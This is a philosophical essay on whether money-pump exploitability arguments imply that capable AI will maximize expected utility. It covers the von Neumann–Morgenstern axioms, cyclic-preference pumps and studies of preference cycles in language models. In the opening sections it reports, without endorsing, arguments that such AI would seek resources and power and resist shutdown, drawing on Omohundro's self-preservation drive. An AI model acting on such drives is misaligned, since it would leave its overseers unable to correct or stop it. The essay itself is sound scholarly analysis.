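# Which kinds of exploitability support coherence arguments about AI goal-directedness

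## The argument from exploitation to expected utility

A coherence argument is an argument that capable agents, including AI systems, will act as expected-utility maximizers because agents that choose in any other way incur needless losses. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky (2017) illustrates such a loss with someone who prefers pineapple pizza to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion. They start with a mushroom slice, pay a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swap the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom for free. They end up with mushroom again and one penny less.

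The argument runs from losses like this one to a prediction:

1. Any agent that does not maximize expected utility will, in some situation, walk into a needless loss.
2. Capable AI will avoid needless losses.
3. So capable AI will act as an expected-utility maximizer.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out the argument in nearly these words in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023). A loss is needless if the agent could have had an alternative that was better in some respect it cares about and worse in none. An agent is exploited when another party induces such a loss by making offers that the agent accepts until it has paid for something it could have kept for free.

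Thornley notes that writers who accept this conclusion usually go on to say that such an AI will look goal-directed, seek resources and power, and resist attempts to shut it down. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes goal-directedness as consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely. This differs from maximizing expected utility, and the step from one to the other needs its own defence. Still, if the argument works, it supports a prediction about AI systems that requires almost no knowledge of how their developers built them.

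### Expected utility and the four axioms

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) gives the example of a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Weighting each payoff by its chance gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3, so the bet is worth £3 on average. But money is a poor measure of what people want. If the £4 is someone's bus fare home, they might rate the desirability of winning at 10, of losing at −12 and of declining the bet at 0. These numbers are utilities, and weighting them by the same chances gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−12) = −1. This is less than 0, so this person does better to decline.

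Expected-utility maximization means choosing the act with the highest probability-weighted sum of utilities, or choosing as if one did. The expected utility of an act a is EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(s, a), where the sum runs over the possible states of the world s, Cr(s) is the agent's degree of belief in s, and U(s, a) is the utility of the outcome if the agent does a in s. An AI can therefore maximize expected utility without storing a table of utilities or doing this arithmetic internally, as long as it makes the same choices as a system that did.

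Why should anyone's choices fit this pattern? The classic answer dates from the 1940s and comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They considered preferences over gambles, counting a sure thing as a gamble with one outcome. Write A ≻ B when the agent prefers A to B, A ≽ B when it either prefers A or is indifferent, and pA + (1−p)C for a gamble that yields A with probability p and otherwise C. The theorem needs four axioms:

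- Completeness: for all A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The agent can rank any two options, if only as equally good.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. The pizza eater breaks this one.
- Independence: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1−p)C ≻ pB + (1−p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same chance of the same third thing into both options leaves their order alone.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1−p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1−q)C. The agent will give up the middling option for a good enough chance of the best one, and will keep it if the risk of the worst is high enough.

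Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that the agent weakly prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected value of u. This is called a representation theorem because it shows that preferences meeting certain conditions can be represented mathematically in a certain way. The converse also holds, so an agent that violates any of the axioms has no such function. Multiplying every value of u by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to every value, gives another function that represents the same preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures.

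A sketch of the proof shows what each axiom contributes. The best outcome is assigned utility 1 and the worst utility 0. For any outcome B in between, completeness and continuity guarantee a probability at which the agent is indifferent between having B for sure and gambling on the best outcome against the worst. That probability is B's utility. Independence then allows B to be replaced by its equivalent gamble inside any larger gamble. If B's utility is 0.6, for instance, a fifty-fifty gamble between B and the worst outcome is as good as a 0.3 chance of the best. Every gamble reduces in this way to a single chance of the best outcome, and transitivity allows all gambles to be ranked by that chance.

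This proof does not involve losses. An agent that breaks an axiom lacks a utility function of the required kind, but the theorem does not establish whether the agent also loses money.

### Three premises

Bales, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, fills that gap by splitting the argument into premises that we can test separately. He writes about artificial general intelligence, and uses the term to mean AI that is at least roughly as capable as humans across the board.

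- Exploitability: for each of the four axioms there is an exploitation argument, which shows that an agent who violates the axiom would accept a series of trades that ends in a guaranteed loss.
- Avoidance: advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way.
- Informativeness: knowing that advanced AI behaves as if it maximizes expected utility helps one to make useful predictions about what it will do.

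The first two premises, together with the representation theorem, entail that advanced AI will act as an expected-utility maximizer. Bales adds the third because a model that fits an AI's behavior is of little use unless it also rules something out. He argues for the second premise from what he calls optimisation power. Developers put great effort into making systems competent, the more capable systems survive, and AI increasingly helps to improve AI. If exploitability hinders competence, these pressures should tend to remove it.

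Bales rejects all three premises as they stand but thinks weaker versions may hold. He points out that successful company boards can have exploitable preferences, and that one can describe any behavior as maximizing some utility function.

### From Omohundro to the present

The argument reached the AI safety literature through Steve Omohundro, whose company Self-Aware Systems worked on AI that improves itself. *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), from a talk he gave that September, starts with the axioms that von Neumann and his successors thought a rational person ought to accept, and questions why an AI with a complicated developmental history would obey them. Omohundro thought it more persuasive to show that violating the axioms harms the agent, so he recast them in terms of "vulnerabilities", each of which is "something that burns up your resources with no benefit from your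 perspective". His example was a driver who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and so drives in circles. An agent with no vulnerabilities, he said, must behave as a rational economic agent, with a utility function and a set of probabilities.

Omohundro also argued that a self-improving AI would look for its own vulnerabilities and remove them before anything exposed them. He contrasted this with a male bird that attacked its own reflection in his car's bumper for hours at a time, every day for a month. The bird's ancestors had never encountered shiny bumpers, so evolution had not corrected the weakness. From this argument he derived four drives that nearly any self-improving AI would share: towards efficiency, self-preservation, the acquisition of resources, and creativity. He described them in *The Basic AI Drives*, published in February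 2008, where he warned that even an AI with harmless goals may do harm unless its designers take care.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, made the argument less dependent on self-improvement. His 2015 Arbital article *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* argues that any strong and general pressure towards competence is enough. An AI that pays for three $50 taxi rides and ends up where it began has wasted $150. The AI or its programmers may notice this, or a training process may reinforce whatever behavior avoids the waste, and none of them needs to care about axioms. Yudkowsky predicts only that humans will not be able to foresee any large violation of coherence, because the AI could easily fix any flaw that humans could easily spot. He also allows that some inconsistencies may do the agent no damage, in which case it has no reason to use even a little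 computing power to remove them. On his account, the pressure is only as strong as the damage, so it matters a great deal what kind of loss an exploitation argument establishes.

His later pizza essay did more to spread the idea that a large family of "coherence theorems" all point towards expected utility. Thornley's title is a reply to that idea, and he argues that the theorems people cite do not establish the first premise. The pizza essay is more careful than its reputation suggests. It concedes in a footnote that nothing in it is really a coherence theorem, and its conclusion concerns how an advanced AI might look to us "by default and barring special cases".

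In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), Katja Grace defends a still weaker claim. She holds that the arguments suggest a pressure toward coherence in advanced AI, but do not show that it must be coherent, and she adds that the pressure may be so weak that it is often irrelevant. To reform itself, an AI must be able to detect the inconsistency, face a realistic enough chance of loss to bother with it, take the loss as a reason to change, and be able to alter its own preferences.

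The stronger form has not gone away. In September 2026 the mathematician Lionel Levine published *Math for AI Safety*, an invitation to colleagues with no background in the field. He states the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, asks why one should expect agents to behave as if they maximize expected utility, and answers that one reason is "selection against exploitable inconsistencies". An agent with intransitive preferences pays its way round a cycle and ends up poorer, so competition may in time favor agents that look like maximizers. His only example of a loss is a cycle, though, which bears on transitivity and leaves the other three axioms without support. (He has a second reason that does not involve exploitation, namely that developers train AI agents by scoring their actions with a numerical reward.)

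Specialists have not settled the matter either. The essay *On The Independence Axiom*, posted in March 2026, argues that an agent can drop independence without becoming exploitable. *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking*, a paper by the philosophers Adam Elga and Johan Gustafsson, appeared the same month. A money pump is a sequence of offers that exploits an agent because of the structure of its preferences.

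### Three kinds of exploitability

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "exploitable" for several different situations. Some agents can be made to pay an exploiter repeatedly. After spending $150 on taxi rides, the traveller in Yudkowsky's example is back in the same city with the same preferences, and so has as much reason to set off as before and will stop only when the money runs out.

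Other agents make a single needless payment. An agent that foresees the whole series of offers will not always trade in a circle, but it may still pay once, at the outset, for something it could have kept for free. Philosophers who argue that a preference is irrational often treat even a penny's loss as enough to show it. It is much less obvious that a loss that small, which might be all the agent suffers, would concern anyone who builds AI systems.

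An agent can also lose to a predictor, someone who forecasts its choice with better than chance accuracy and sets the payoffs accordingly. Suppose a seller can guess which of several goods a buyer will pick, and arranges for that one to be worth less than its price. The buyer may lose on average even if its preferences have no cycles or gaps and satisfy all four axioms. The loss casts doubt on how the buyer works out what to expect from each option. This kind of loss therefore cannot support the coherence argument the way a cycle does, even though both are called exploitation.

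### Irrational, or merely unlikely to last?

Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) is the fullest attempt to back the axioms with exploitation arguments, and its conclusions are about rationality. He defines a money-pump argument as one showing that an otherwise rational agent who violates some requirement would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew the decision problem in advance. One possible situation is enough, however far-fetched. Gustafsson treats the loss as a symptom and aims to criticize the structure of the preferences behind it.

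Thornley points out that philosophers infer that agents are rationally required to satisfy an axiom, whereas writers on AI safety infer that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy it. The second inference is a prediction, and it works only if the losses from violating the axiom cause some person or process to remove the offending preference. It therefore matters how large the losses are, how often they occur, and what it would take to remove the preference.

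Showing that an AI is irrational does not show that it will be pushed to change, or vice versa. Suppose an AI has circular preferences about a rare mineral that nobody else can get. If Gustafsson is right, those preferences are irrational, but nobody can profit from them and nothing pushes the AI to give them up. Now suppose an AI loses money because it could not have known which offers were coming. It may have done nothing irrational, but a training process that penalizes losses could well change it anyway.

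Whether a given case of exploitation supports either conclusion depends mostly on five questions.

- Does the agent know all the offers in advance? If it does not, the philosopher can put the loss down to ignorance and leave the preferences alone. For the forecaster this is less of an excuse, since real agents seldom know what they will be offered next.
- Does the exploiter know more than the agent? Gustafsson rules this out, because losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. A perfect expected-utility maximizer can lose money to an investor who understands the stock market better. The condition is awkward for cases with predictors, where the exploiter's whole advantage is a forecast of what the agent will do.
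- Is every step forced? A money pump is forcing if the agent's preferences require each step that leads to the loss. If they merely allow it, the agent could equally well have chosen otherwise, and one needs some further reason to think that it would not.
- Is the loss certain, or only expected? Continuity is the troublesome axiom here. Consider an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but will keep B rather than accept any risk of C, however small, for the sake of A. Such an agent will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of C from a gamble on A, and the same penny to remove a risk of 0.01%. That may be foolish, but the penny does buy something. Bales calls it quasi-exploitation, and Gustafsson too grants that his argument for continuity is only almost a money pump. So at least one of the four axioms has no exploitation argument behind it in the strict sense.
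- How likely is the situation to arise? An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right goods to offer. Even then, Bales observes, there are usually easier methods, such as fraud, threats or superior information, and satisfying the axioms is no protection against those. A run of ordinary events could also lead an agent into the same losses with no exploiter present, as happens to Omohundro's driver, who burns fuel that nobody else collects. Bales accepts this, but thinks it gives an AI reason to avoid only the losses that are likely to come up on their own, which is a good deal less than satisfying every axiom everywhere.

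## Cyclic preferences and payments that can be repeated

The best-known money pump dates from 1955, when Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published an example about academic jobs, which they credited to Norman Dalkey. *Money-Pump Arguments* retells it as a scene in a dean's office. A candidate has been offered a full professorship at $5,000 a year. The dean could instead offer an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate will give up $500 for one step in rank but not $1,000 for two, so they prefer full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. The dean wants $20 for each change of contract.

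| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Why the candidate accepts | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full, $5,000 | Assistant, $6,000 | $1,000 more pay outweighs two steps in rank | $20 |
| 2 | Assistant, $6,000 | Associate, $5,500 | One step in rank outweighs $500 | $40 |
| 3 | Associate, $5,500 | Full, $5,000 | One step in rank outweighs $500 | $60 |

The candidate now holds the original contract and has $60 less, and the dean offers the assistant professorship again. The $60 is gone whichever contract they end up with, so it gives them no reason to refuse a fourth trade. Ten rounds would cost the candidate $600. The dean only has to keep each fee below what the change is worth to the candidate.

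A sane agent can acquire cyclic preferences in several ordinary ways, as Rabinowicz describes in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000). Suppose an agent compares options two at a time and prefers the one that wins on more criteria. With a hundred options and a hundred criteria, its preferences can form a cycle through all the options, even though ninety-nine criteria favor each step. Or suppose people keep taking a shortcut across a lawn. Each crossing saves time and does no visible damage, so one more always looks worthwhile, yet everyone would prefer the untouched lawn to the one they end up with.

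### What foresight changes

The candidate in the table is short-sighted because they treat each offer as if it were the only one. Having a plan is not enough to protect them. They might look over the possible results, decide that the associate professorship is good enough, and plan to stop after two trades. But once they have it, the dean offers the full professorship for $20. They prefer that to keeping the associate professorship, so they drop the plan.

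A more careful candidate uses backward induction, which means predicting their later choices first and using those predictions to make the earlier ones. Suppose the candidate knows that the dean will make the three offers in the table and will leave for good as soon as the candidate refuses one.

- At the third offer they would hold the associate professorship, having paid $40. They prefer the full professorship even at another $20, so they would accept.
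- At the second offer, accepting would therefore lead to the full professorship with $60 gone. Refusing would leave them with the assistant professorship and only $20 gone. They prefer that, so they would refuse.
- At the first offer, accepting would therefore get them the assistant professorship for $20, and refusing would leave them with the full professorship. They prefer the assistant professorship, so they accept.

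The candidate makes one trade and stops. They have paid $20 for a contract that they could not have got for free and that they prefer to their original one, so the dean has not exploited them. In Gustafsson's version, only the third trade has a fee, and the foresighted candidate pays nothing.

Rabinowicz shows that this holds for cycles of any length and any number of planned rounds, as long as a refusal ends the offers. An agent that correctly predicts where its first trade will lead makes that trade only if it prefers the result to what it already has. So it can't end up with its original holding minus some money. For years many philosophers, including Rabinowicz, thought this defeated the money pump.

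### An exploiter who keeps asking

In the autumn of 1997 he found a way round it by making the exploiter persistent. If the agent refuses an offer, the exploiter makes the same offer again at the next stage. Suppose the dean will make exactly three offers, including any repeats. The outcome then depends only on how many the candidate accepts. If they accept none, they keep the full professorship. If they accept one, they have the assistant professorship and have paid $20. If they accept two, they have the associate professorship and have paid $40 in total. If they accept all three, they have the full professorship again and have paid $60.

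At the last stage the candidate accepts whatever the dean offers, because they always prefer it to what they hold. They know this at the second stage. If they have already traded once, accepting leads to three trades in total and refusing leads to two, and they prefer the full professorship after paying $60 to the associate professorship after paying $40. If they have not yet traded, accepting leads to two trades and refusing leads to one, and they prefer the associate professorship after paying $40 to the assistant professorship after paying $20. So they accept in both cases. At the first stage they can therefore expect two more trades whatever they do, so the choice is again between three trades and two, and they accept. They foresee the whole sequence and still end up in the position they started with, $60 poorer.

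Refusing an offer no longer stops the dean from making more. It only reduces the number of trades by one, and the candidate always prefers the result of one more trade. The same reasoning works for a longer series of offers, provided that the fees never grow large enough to reverse a preference.

The calculation's weak point is that, to decide about the first offer, the candidate has to predict what they would do after refusing it. If the calculation is right, refusing is irrational, and people who have just acted irrationally have less reason to trust themselves to choose well next time. Gustafsson shows how this doubt can block the pump. Suppose the candidate expects to refuse the other two offers if they accept the first, and to accept the other two if they refuse it. Accepting the first then leads to the assistant professorship and refusing it leads to the associate one, so they refuse.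 The only mistake they predict is refusing the last offer, which they would do only after accepting the first, and accepting the first is itself irrational given what they expect. A rational agent could therefore hold these expectations.

The candidate still ends up worse off, having paid $40 and left with the associate professorship, which they like less than their original contract. But they have not paid to get that contract back, and Gustafsson agrees that rationality can hardly require people to keep trusting themselves after an irrational step. Rabinowicz is less worried about short pumps, where an agent could treat one or two lapses as isolated mistakes. His *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (2001) describes a sequence that avoids the contested assumption. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020), which he wrote with Gustafsson, avoids it with a single payment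 at the start.

The objection concerns what rationality requires an agent to believe about itself after a mistake, so it matters much less to someone who wants to predict behavior. An AI that remains confident in its later choices will pay, whether or not rationality requires that confidence.

Rabinowicz himself does not conclude that cyclic preferences are irrational. He compares the agent to a married couple who share their assets but make separate decisions about them. The wife ranks y first, x second and z last, while the husband prefers z to y. A trader gives the wife y for x, then gives the husband z for y, then gives the wife x for z, charging a fee each time. Neither spouse has cyclic preferences and each choice is reasonable, but together they lose money. Rabinowicz thinks that one person at different times can be in much the same position, and that being unable to control one's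 later choices is a misfortune rather than a failure of rationality.

Gustafsson responds to a similar comparison, in which two players harm each other even though each acts sensibly, and his response also applies to the couple. The trouble in both cases depends on two people wanting different things. The candidate wants the same things at every stage and knows the earlier choices, so one would expect them to be able to coordinate their own choices. If they cannot, the cycle is the problem. This seems right, but it counts only against the preferences as a whole. Each acceptance may still be the best choice available to someone with those preferences.

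### What the extra rounds add

A single payment is enough to support the charge of irrationality, but the number of rounds matters a good deal for predictions about AI. A developer could easily overlook a single loss of $20. A loss of $60 a round, repeated over many rounds, will show up in almost any measure of a system's performance, and each round gives the system, its developers or its training process another chance to correct the problem. The table overstates the danger in one respect, because only the short-sighted candidate pays indefinitely. Rabinowicz's proof works backwards from a last offer, so it shows that a persistent exploiter can pump a foresighted agent for any finite number of rounds, but it does not apply to a series with no last offer.

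But repetition also makes the loss easy to notice, so anyone who keeps buying back their own contract would presumably stop eventually. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), the psychologists Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig looked for evidence that people get caught in money pumps. They found 107 articles, none of which showed a person being continually exploited through intransitive choices among three or more options.

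Researchers found more evidence on a related inconsistency called preference reversal. Many people who choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one still put a higher price on the unlikely one. Suppose someone prefers a lottery ticket for the likely prize, but values it at $3 and a ticket for the unlikely prize at $5. They buy the unlikely ticket for $5, swap it for the likely one, and sell that for $3, which leaves them with no ticket and $2 less than they started with.

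Of the 1,036 articles found by this second search, only four tested whether such reversals cost people anything. In one, by Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, the experimenters exploited participants over repeated rounds. The rate of reversals started at 33%, halved after three rounds and was below 5% after the ninth. Chu and Chu counted 55 reversals in one group before the exploitation began and one after three transactions. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien found that reversals stayed about as common, but the average cost of each fell by 39%. Results are more mixed when nobody exploits the inconsistency. Reversals became rarer in several market experiments, but Loomes, Starmer and Sugden saw no decline over six rounds with real money.

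Arkes and colleagues take all this as a reason to doubt that coherence is a good general standard of rationality, though they grant that a lack of evidence of harm from incoherence is not evidence that it is harmless. The same results could also support the coherence argument, which needs exploitation to push agents toward coherence, because most people soon corrected their inconsistency once somebody exploited it. But the evidence is thin, since it comes from only four studies of people and concerns reversals between two bets, not cycles among three or more options.

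Gustafsson welcomes the finding too. He argues that if agents have to change their preferences to escape the pump, their escape doesn't vindicate the preferences they started with. He would find it more worrying if otherwise rational people refused to change and let others keep exploiting them. He also points out that if an agent can revise its preferences partway through, the description of the problem should include that option from the start. If the drawbacks of revising are large enough, the agent will prefer not to do it, and the dean can keep exploiting the agent.

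This reply is convincing if the agent revises its preferences. But the candidate might just learn to stay out of the dean's office, which would end the losses but leave the cycle intact, so it could cause losses again with the next employer. In the experiments where reversals became rarer, people's choices and prices became more consistent with each other, so they had learned more than to avoid the trader. Whether an AI would revise its preferences generally or only change its behavior where it loses money probably depends on how varied its losses are. A system that loses money in one kind of deal has reason to change how it handles that kind of deal, which falls well short of maximizing expected utility everywhere.

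### Endless offers that trap a maximizer

If the dean's pump is so damning because its losses have no limit, then it is a problem if an expected-utility maximizer can suffer such losses too. Several puzzles about infinite series of offers seem to show that it can. In one that Gustafsson discusses, an exploiter keeps offering the agent more money. The agent can refuse at any point and leave with what it has received so far, but if it accepts every offer in the infinite series, it must return everything and make a further payment. Each offer looks like an improvement, so an agent that prefers more money to less seems bound to accept them all, and it then pays for what it could have kept for free.

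Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) give another example in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*. Donald Trump is in Purgatory, and God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends one day in Hell. He accepts. As he comes out of Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell, and he accepts again. This repeats forever, so he never gets to Heaven. Their first diagnosis is that he should have considered which later offers he was going to accept, which is what saved the foresighted candidate.

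They then construct a case that this does not solve. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, so that the whole series takes an hour. She may eat any finite number, but if she takes infinitely many, she loses her place in the Garden of Eden, which matters to her more than any amount of apple. Taking the first piece is better whatever she does later. If she takes only finitely many of the others, one more does no harm, and if she takes infinitely many, she will have to leave anyway and may as well have the extra piece. The same is true of every other piece.

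According to Arntzenius and colleagues, what Eve should do depends on how much control she has over her later choices. If she can bind herself irrevocably, she can settle on taking some large finite number of pieces. If she is sure that taking the first piece would lead her to take all the rest, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse all the rest, she should refuse. But if she can't bind herself and is certain that her present choice has no influence on her later ones, she is rationally required to take every piece. She then loses the Garden, and they write that such agents suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

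Gustafsson rejects the corresponding conclusion about the endless offers of money, with a short proof. Suppose that rationality requires the agent to accept every offer. An agent using backward induction would predict this, and would see at the first offer that accepting eventually leads to a loss while refusing leaves it with what it has. So it should refuse, which contradicts the supposition. He also argues, using a slightly more cautious form of backward induction, that rationality does not even permit accepting every offer. He notes that the proof does not assume the agent can bind itself or influence its later choices.

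But the proof does assume that a refusal ends the series. In the Garden, Satan still offers Eve all the other pieces if she refuses the first. If she predicts that she will take those, she will lose her place either way, so she has no reason to refuse the first piece and no contradiction arises. Gustafsson's proof therefore works for his own example but not for Eve's. Rabinowicz's persistent exploiter defeated foresight in the same way, by continuing to make offers after a refusal.

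Philosophers still disagree about her case. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that a decision rule that leads to disaster should not be excused merely because the disaster happens only to agents who cannot bind themselves. Bartha, Barker and Hájek, in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, consider several ways out and conclude that if none of them works, money-pump arguments are invalid, because agents with no obvious flaw in their preferences fall into the same trap. That would seriously weaken the claim that cyclic preferences are irrational. It would have little bearing on AI, because no machine will ever get through infinitely many decisions, whereas the dean's case needs only three.

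### Forgoing a gain and paying for nothing

The endless offers of money raise another difficulty, which affects agents that satisfy every axiom as much as those that do not. Suppose an agent sensibly stops at $1,000. It could have had $1,001 by accepting one more offer, and the same would be true at every later sum, so whatever the agent does, it passes up money that it could certainly have had.

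If passing up a certain gain were a sign of irrationality, everybody facing these offers would be irrational. Gustafsson avoids this conclusion by counting only exploitation as a sign of irrationality. An agent that leaves with $1,000 has passed up a gain, but it still has everything it came with, and the exploiter has gained nothing from it. The candidate who buys back their own contract has paid the dean and received nothing in return. When the offers never end, no set of preferences can prevent an agent from passing up gains, but an expected-utility maximizer can always avoid being exploited by refusing.

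The difference between losing a dollar and failing to gain one does seem to matter for the coherence argument, even if an agent that cares only about money has no reason to distinguish them. If the offers never run out, stopping at $1,000 is a needless loss by the usual definition, because the agent could have had another dollar for free. Even a perfect maximizer therefore incurs needless losses, so the premise that capable AI will avoid them requires something impossible. Limiting the premise to finite series of offers solves the problem with no drawback, because a finite series always has a best total.

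### Cycles in language models

Whether this applies to AI depends partly on whether AI systems have cyclic preferences. Current language models have some, though how many varies by subject and model. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between pairs of investment portfolios. For sets of three choices in which the first two implied the third, they measured how often the model made the implied choice. Four models always did, and Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest score, 0.857. Buchanan and Foster warn that another party could use a cycle to drain money from whoever the model is acting for. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues compared 23 models on a much wider range of outcomes and found that larger models had fewer cycles.

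Models' choices are less consistent on moral questions and matters of taste. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly gave seven open-weight models every pair from lists of fifty items. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. To test whether noise could explain such cycles, they used a condition that holds for any single ranking with independent random errors. If a model picks one item over a second at least half the time, and the second over a third at least half the time, it should pick the first over the third at least as often as the higher of those two rates. The models violated this condition too often for noise to explain, even on factual questions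 such as which of two cities has more people. A mixture of several consistent rankings, one of which is picked at random for each answer, often predicted the choices better.

On that account a language model resembles Rabinowicz's couple, except that the spouse who replies is chosen at random. An exploiter could not count on the model accepting any particular trade, but could repeat a refused offer until the model answered from the other ranking. None of these three studies offered the models a series of trades at a price, so they show that the cycles exist but not that anyone can profit from them.

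The dean's case therefore supports a fairly narrow prediction. If a capable AI repeatedly trades the same few goods and somebody keeps track of the money, a cycle in its preferences among those goods is unlikely to last, because it costs more the longer it goes on and the remedy is easy to find. The prediction does not depend on whether the cycle is irrational, or on what a rational agent should believe after a mistake. But it applies only where this kind of trading takes place. Arkes and colleagues cite a model by Houston, McNamara and Steer of an animal trying to survive the winter, in which the best choices among three feeding places form a cycle when the animal's energy reserves are moderate. The animal makes no payment when it switches, and natural selection would favor the cycle.

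## A single payment by an agent that sees every offer coming

The persistent dean could exploit a candidate with foresight only if the candidate kept trusting their own judgement after a mistake. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* describes a sequence of offers that works without that trust. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call it the Upfront Money Pump because the agent makes its only payment at the start.

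The candidate has the same preferences as before (full professorship over associate, associate over assistant, assistant over full) and holds the contract for the full professorship. The dean announces three offers and will stop as soon as the candidate accepts one:

1. Pay $20 and keep the full professorship.
2. Swap it for the associate professorship, at no charge.
3. Swap it for the assistant professorship, at no charge.

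A candidate who refuses all three offers keeps the full professorship and pays nothing, so the first offer looks absurd. If A is the full professorship, then A with $20 less is a souring of A, written A−, which means that it is slightly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. Nobody would pick A− over A if offered just the two. But the candidate can work out, by reasoning backward from the last offer, that they aren't choosing between A− and A.

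- At the third offer they would choose between the assistant and the full professorship. They prefer the assistant one, so they would accept.
- At the second offer, refusing would therefore lead to the assistant professorship. They prefer the associate one, so they would accept.
- At the first offer, refusing would therefore lead to the associate professorship. They prefer the full one even with $20 gone, so they pay.

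A short-sighted candidate, who treats each offer as if it were the only one, would do better. They would refuse to pay when they get nothing in return, refuse the associate professorship, and then accept the assistant professorship, which they prefer to their original contract and get for free. Unlike the dean's first scheme, which exploited candidates' failure to look ahead, this one works only on candidates who do look ahead.

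Rabinowicz came close to this design in 2001 with a sequence in which the agent passes up a sure gain, but he still thought that taking money from such an agent required the contested assumption about trust. In the new pump, the agent pays at the beginning instead of missing a gain at the end. The pump also works for cycles of any length. The exploiter first offers to let the agent pay to keep what it has, then offers the other options one by one, in the order of the cycle.

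### Why refusing to pay is irrational

In the persistent dean's scheme, the candidate had to predict how they would behave after a mistake. In the Upfront Money Pump, the candidate ends the dealings whenever they follow backward induction. They reach a later offer only by refusing an earlier one, so Gustafsson and Rabinowicz can argue by contradiction.

Suppose that refusing to pay is rational. The candidate then reaches the second offer without having made a mistake, so they still choose rationally and expect to go on doing so. Suppose that refusing the second offer is rational too. Then they would also reach the third offer without a mistake, and would accept the assistant professorship. But if they can foresee that, they should take the associate professorship instead, so refusing the second offer is not rational. They would therefore accept the second offer, and refusing to pay would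 lead to the associate professorship, which they like less than the full professorship minus $20. So refusing to pay is not rational, which contradicts the starting assumption.

The argument doesn't depend on what the candidate would do after an irrational choice. Suppose a candidate expects that, if they refuse the first offer, they will refuse all the others and keep their contract for free. Refusing the first offer then looks sensible. But if it is sensible, their judgement is still good when the second offer comes, and with their preferences they would accept it. Holding the expectation therefore gives them a reason to abandon that expectation, which was not true of the doubts that blocked the earlier pump.

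Gustafsson and Rabinowicz reply that paying can be rational, so the candidate is not bound to act irrationally whatever they do. A candidate who expects to take the associate professorship after refusing has a good reason to pay.

### A single payment of a million dollars

A single payment can be large. Suppose that, however much the candidate pays in total, they still prefer each contract to the next one in the cycle when the preferred contract costs a cent more. The dean draws up a much longer list of offers. The last is the assistant professorship for one cent, the one before it is the associate professorship for two cents, and the one before that is the full professorship for three. Prices keep rising by a cent per offer back to the first, which is the full professorship for $1,000,000.02.

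At the last offer, the candidate would pay a cent for the assistant professorship. At the offer before that, they would rather pay two cents for the associate professorship. Reasoning backward in this way through every offer, they expect that refusing the first would leave them with the associate professorship for $1,000,000.01. They prefer the full professorship at a cent more, so they accept the first offer and pay $1,000,000.02 for a contract they already had.

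The list contains 100,000,002 offers, but the dean makes only the first. An agent pays only if it believes that the dean would make the rest and if its preferences hold at every price. Someone choosing between salaries of $5,000 and $6,000 doesn't have a million dollars, and would presumably stop caring about academic rank long before the price got that high. The variant shows that a single payment has no fixed upper limit, but it doesn't show that AI systems are likely to make large payments.

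### From one possible loss to a verdict on every situation

The $20 is a fact about one odd negotiation. To conclude that cyclic preferences are irrational, *Money-Pump Arguments* relies on two principles.

The Principle of Unexploitability applies to an agent that knows what offers are coming and has exactly one available plan that amounts to walking away from all of them. If that plan would leave the agent with X, it is irrational for the agent to follow another available plan that leaves it with X−, and so knowingly pay for what it could have kept for free. A plan is available if the agent can follow it intentionally.

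The verdict extends to all situations under the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability. If a combination of preferences would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in even one possible situation, it is irrational in every situation. Gustafsson defends this on the grounds that there is no such thing as rational luck. If two candidates have the same cyclic preferences, but only one works for a dean who has thought of this scheme, it would be strange to call only that candidate irrational, since the two differ only in their employers.

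He adds a more technical assumption, that anyone who prefers one thing to another would pay at least a tiny amount to get the thing they prefer. Without it, an agent could escape every money pump by refusing to pay for anything.

I find it hard to see how the second principle could support a forecast.

The force of Gustafsson's argument depends on ignoring how likely a situation is to arise, and he says the argument does not aim to show that acyclic preferences are useful. A training process, however, responds only to losses that occur, in use or in testing.

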